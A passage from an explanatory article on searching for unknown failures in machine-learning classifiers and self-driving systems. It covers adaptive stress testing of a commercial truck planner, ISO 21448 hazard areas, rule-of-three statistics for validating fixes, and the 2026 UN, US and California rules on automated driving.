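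The comparison somewhat overstates the game's advantage, because workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, and the pages they tried and dropped weren't counted. But the errors they found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the classifier had passed an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, while in most errors from the random sample it was only narrowly wrong. The errors the workers found also shared some patterns, since a new model trained on some of them could classify the others fairly well.

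In early versions of the game, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hateful, because they could find these by looking through flagged pages. They tended to overlook hateful pages that the classifier had passed as harmless, which were much rarer and had nothing to draw attention to them. The researchers had to make finding these pages a separate task.

Even with the right incentive, people search for what comes to mind. Attenberg and colleagues mention real web pages that express hatred of dwarves and of data miners, which few workers would think to look for. If a company paid people to fool a robotaxi, most would probably try an ambulance or a child behind a parked car. Hardly anyone would guess that a car might stop correctly for a school bus, then drive on because its software determined that it was in the bus's way.

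*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a way to help people think of unknown failures. Software learns simple rules that approximate how a classifier reaches its confident answers, and workers try to think of counterexamples to those rules. For example, if the rule is that white animals are cats, a worker can easily think of a white dog.

### Teaching an opponent to cause a crash

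A driving system makes a long series of decisions that affect one another, so developers can't test it only on single images. They run it through simulated traffic thousands of times with random variations. But a good system rarely crashes in these runs, and a run without a crash reveals little.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) replaces the random variations with a reinforcement learning agent that learns to cause a collision. The agent controls something uncertain in the simulation, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how large the sensor errors are. AST also rewards the agent for choosing likely events, because otherwise it might learn to cause crashes that no driver could prevent, for example by making every sensor fail at once.

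Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Three of the nine researchers worked for Torc Robotics, a trucking company that supported the project. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At every time step, the agent shifts the position at which the truck perceives that vehicle. Small shifts count as more likely than large ones, and the typical lengthwise shift grows from about 1 metre at close range to 2 metres at a distance of 50. The agent's reward is

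$$\begin{cases} \log p(a_t) & \text{for each shift } a_t \\ 0 & \text{at the end, if there was a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\, d_{min} & \text{at the end, if there was none} \end{cases}$$

where p is the likelihood of the shift, d_min is the closest that the two vehicles came, and α and c are constants that the researchers choose. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying likelihoods, so among all crashes, the agent scores highest with the likeliest series of shifts. The penalty for a run without a crash is smaller when the vehicles came close, which gives the agent something to improve on before it has caused its first collision.

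The researchers also tested diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), in which a generative model produces a whole series of shifts at once. After each round, they kept the 30% of series that brought the vehicles closest together and retrained the model on those.

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-likelihood of the shifts | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
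| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Counting the 1,000 runs each trained on, AST and DiFS used about two thirds as many simulations as the random test, which found no failures. The truck's software was hard to make fail. By comparison, a simple driver model that researchers often use in such tests crashed in 40% of random runs.

The 94.6% measures how well the agent learned to cause crashes, not the truck's failure rate, and it depends on the settings. In preliminary tests with the same truck software, raising α from 500 to 10,000 increased the share of runs with a crash from 45% to 96%.

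AST also relied on much less likely shifts than DiFS did. Their log-likelihoods differed by almost 1,400, and each unit is a factor of about 2.7, so the difference is enormous even after allowing for the lower scores that longer runs get. Sensors that meet the assumed specification would almost never produce AST's typical errors.

DiFS found only nine collisions, but its shifts were about as likely as the random ones. In four, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The planner could have prevented the other five, so an engineer should probably look at those first.

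### From a list of crashes to a cause

Engineers can't tell directly from hundreds of crashes what to repair, so Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 of AST's crashes, much as Lakkaraju and colleagues grouped similar images. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The crashes fell into three groups. From each group, the researchers rebuilt a typical series of perception errors, which they call an "eigenfailure". Replaying these series caused a collision in every scenario they tried. The patterns also show that the truck is usually most sensitive to errors just before impact.

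Some of the pattern comes from the agent and not from the truck. To cause a crash, the agent had to make the other vehicle appear too far to the left, but it first shifted the vehicle's apparent position to the right, which didn't help. AST also tends to find one way of causing a crash and repeat it, a problem called mode collapse. After fixing that weakness, a developer would have to train the agent again to look for another. DiFS finds more varied failures but needs about 20 times as much computation per collision.

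### What a simulator leaves out

A search can only combine the conditions and errors that the simulator includes. The agent in the truck test could report the wrong position for the nearest vehicle, but it could not make that vehicle disappear or change its label, so the same search on Uber's software would have missed the labelling fault in Tempe. If the simulated roads are always dry, no search will reveal that a car drives into floodwater.

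The estimates of what is likely can also be wrong. Warner and colleagues treated their assumed sensor errors as the most a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the errors of real sensors. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Their argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but less so for their timing. The reward treats the error at each step as independent of the last, but a real sensor that misjudges a trailer may misjudge it in the same way for several seconds. AST would score a large, persistent error like this as almost impossible. The researchers have not yet tested whether the simulated crashes would also happen on the road.

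### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard procedure for dealing with unknown hazards, set out in ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. Another standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed chip. Uber's software followed its design when it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so that hazard would fall under ISO 21448.

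The standard divides the situations a vehicle might meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | *Area 1:* a dry road in daylight that the car has handled many times | *Area 2:* low sun, which engineers know can blind the camera |
| **Unknown** | *Area 4:* trees of a new colour, which make no difference to the driving | *Area 3:* a combination of features that nobody has tested, which sends the car past a school bus |

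Engineers aim to make both hazardous areas acceptably small before release. They first specify what the vehicle should do and where it will drive, then look for weaknesses in the design and conditions that could trigger them. For each hazard they find, they can improve the sensors or software, or restrict where the vehicle goes, and then test whether the change worked. A successful change moves a situation from Area 2 to Area 1.

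Area 3 requires a different kind of test, because nobody can list the situations in it. Engineers drive long distances on public roads, run simulations with random variations, and use searches such as AST. Once they find a dangerous situation, it belongs to Area 2, and they can treat it like any other known hazard. They then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After release, the company keeps watching for situations it missed.

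The rate of new discoveries gives a rough idea of the size of Area 3, which nobody can measure directly. A statistical rule that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 test drives produced 40 kinds of dangerous situation that came up only once, about one in every 250 further drives would produce another new kind. The software would then not be ready for release, even if it handled every situation already found.

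### How many clean encounters prove a fix

Suppose that a company repairs its software, and its cars then meet 300 stopped school buses without a violation. If the true violation rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n clean encounters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

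The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

Showing that cars illegally pass fewer than 1% of stopped school buses isn't good enough for a large fleet. If the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week, a 1% rate would mean 30 illegal passes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks at that pace. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 encounters. Without a count of encounters, nobody can apply this test to Waymo's school bus fix.

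The random test of the truck doesn't conflict with the crashes that AST and DiFS found. By the same rule, with no collisions in 2,000 runs, the failure rate under the assumed errors could still be as high as 0.15%, or one cut-in in about 670.

Test encounters have to be a fair sample of what the cars will meet, and blind spots make this difficult. Suppose a car fails whenever a bus has stopped just beyond a bend, and one in 1,000 stopped buses is in such a place. A random sample of 300 stopped buses has a 74% chance of including none of these. Thirty thousand encounters on one straight street would also include none. Testers who suspect a problem with bends can find it in an afternoon by driving around them, so a good search can be far more useful than extra miles.

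No test fleet can drive far enough to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. Human drivers have about six fatal crashes per 271 million miles, so a company would need about 135 million miles without one to show that its cars are no worse.

### Why a software update weakens earlier evidence

These calculations assume that the software does not change. At four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in February 2026, 135 million miles would take about eight months. A company that updates its software every few weeks will therefore never drive enough miles on one version to draw conclusions about deaths.

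Old evidence doesn't become worthless after an update, since most of the car's behaviour may stay the same. But it can't reveal whether the update broke something. Suppose that one update in 50 damages the car's behaviour at school buses, so that it fails in 1% of encounters. Just after an update, the chance that this has happened is 2%, whether the previous version had 30,000 clean encounters or 30 million. Clean encounters with the new version do lower it. After 300 of them, the chance is

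$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99^{300}}{0.02 \times 0.99^{300} + 0.98} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1%.

Developers can rely more on earlier evidence if they can show what an update doesn't change. A new design for the passenger's screen, for example, shouldn't affect braking. Such limits are much harder to show for a learned controller, because retraining a network on construction zones can change the weights it uses to recognise school buses. Separate pieces of software can also interact, as when Waymo's new predictions made a courtesy feature hazardous.

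Developers can catch the return of old errors inexpensively by running each new version through simulations of recorded encounters. But these simulations cover only recorded situations. They also become less realistic when the new version drives differently, because road users replayed exactly as recorded don't react to the change. Giving the update to a few cars first limits the harm from failures the simulations miss, and the company can count the encounters those cars handle without error before it updates the rest.

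### What regulators require

Regulators can't repeat all of a company's tests, so several of the new rules require a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is meant for. For example, a company could support the claim that its cars stop for school buses by describing the hazards it considered, how it searched for others, and how many encounters with school buses its current software has handled correctly.

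In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (ADS). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring their vehicles after release. One amendment, dated two weeks before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), proposed that manufacturers also document the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

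The rules do not specify how much evidence is enough. The law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the draft contained general requirements, such as not causing a collision, but no numerical thresholds. A manufacturer could therefore cite 300 or 30,000 clean encounters, and the authority would have to judge whether that was enough. In October 2026, a European Commission paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) included the testing of safety cases among the points needing further work.

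The rules come in two versions, under separate international agreements. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives these countries six months to object, so their version was not yet in force in early December. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

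The United States, Canada and China voted for the other version, which falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is then expected to begin its own process of adopting the rules into national law, but may decide that it cannot. China is drafting mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that are more detailed than the global text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not adopt the global text as law.

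NHTSA is working on a different kind of rule, which would define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and set tests to measure them. Federal law requires US vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, and the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July that manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle passes (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). The agency aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends.

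Fixed tests are better suited to known hazards. A regulator can park a school bus on a test track, switch on its red lights and observe whether the car waits. Such a test might have exposed the defect in Waymo's August 2025 release before it went out. But manufacturers will design their software to pass tests they know about, and passing them is weak evidence about hazards nobody thought to include. A safety case can also cover the search for unknown hazards, but the manufacturer writes it, and reviewers have to notice what is missing.

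California requires a minimum test distance as well as a safety case. Its rules of 28 April 2026 extend to heavy trucks for the first time (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies start with a safety driver, move on to driverless testing and then apply for commercial service. The minimum for each phase is 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*).

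For cars, a 50,000-mile test can expose only very poor systems. A fleet that had injury crashes at the same rate per mile as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark would have an 83% chance of finishing the test without one. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

The usefulness of a safety case depends on who reads it. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. At a hearing on a draft of the bill, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that it did not require companies to submit their safety cases to the government routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. His objection seems right, because a company's own engineers are likely to miss the same hazards in reviewing the safety case that they missed in designing the car.
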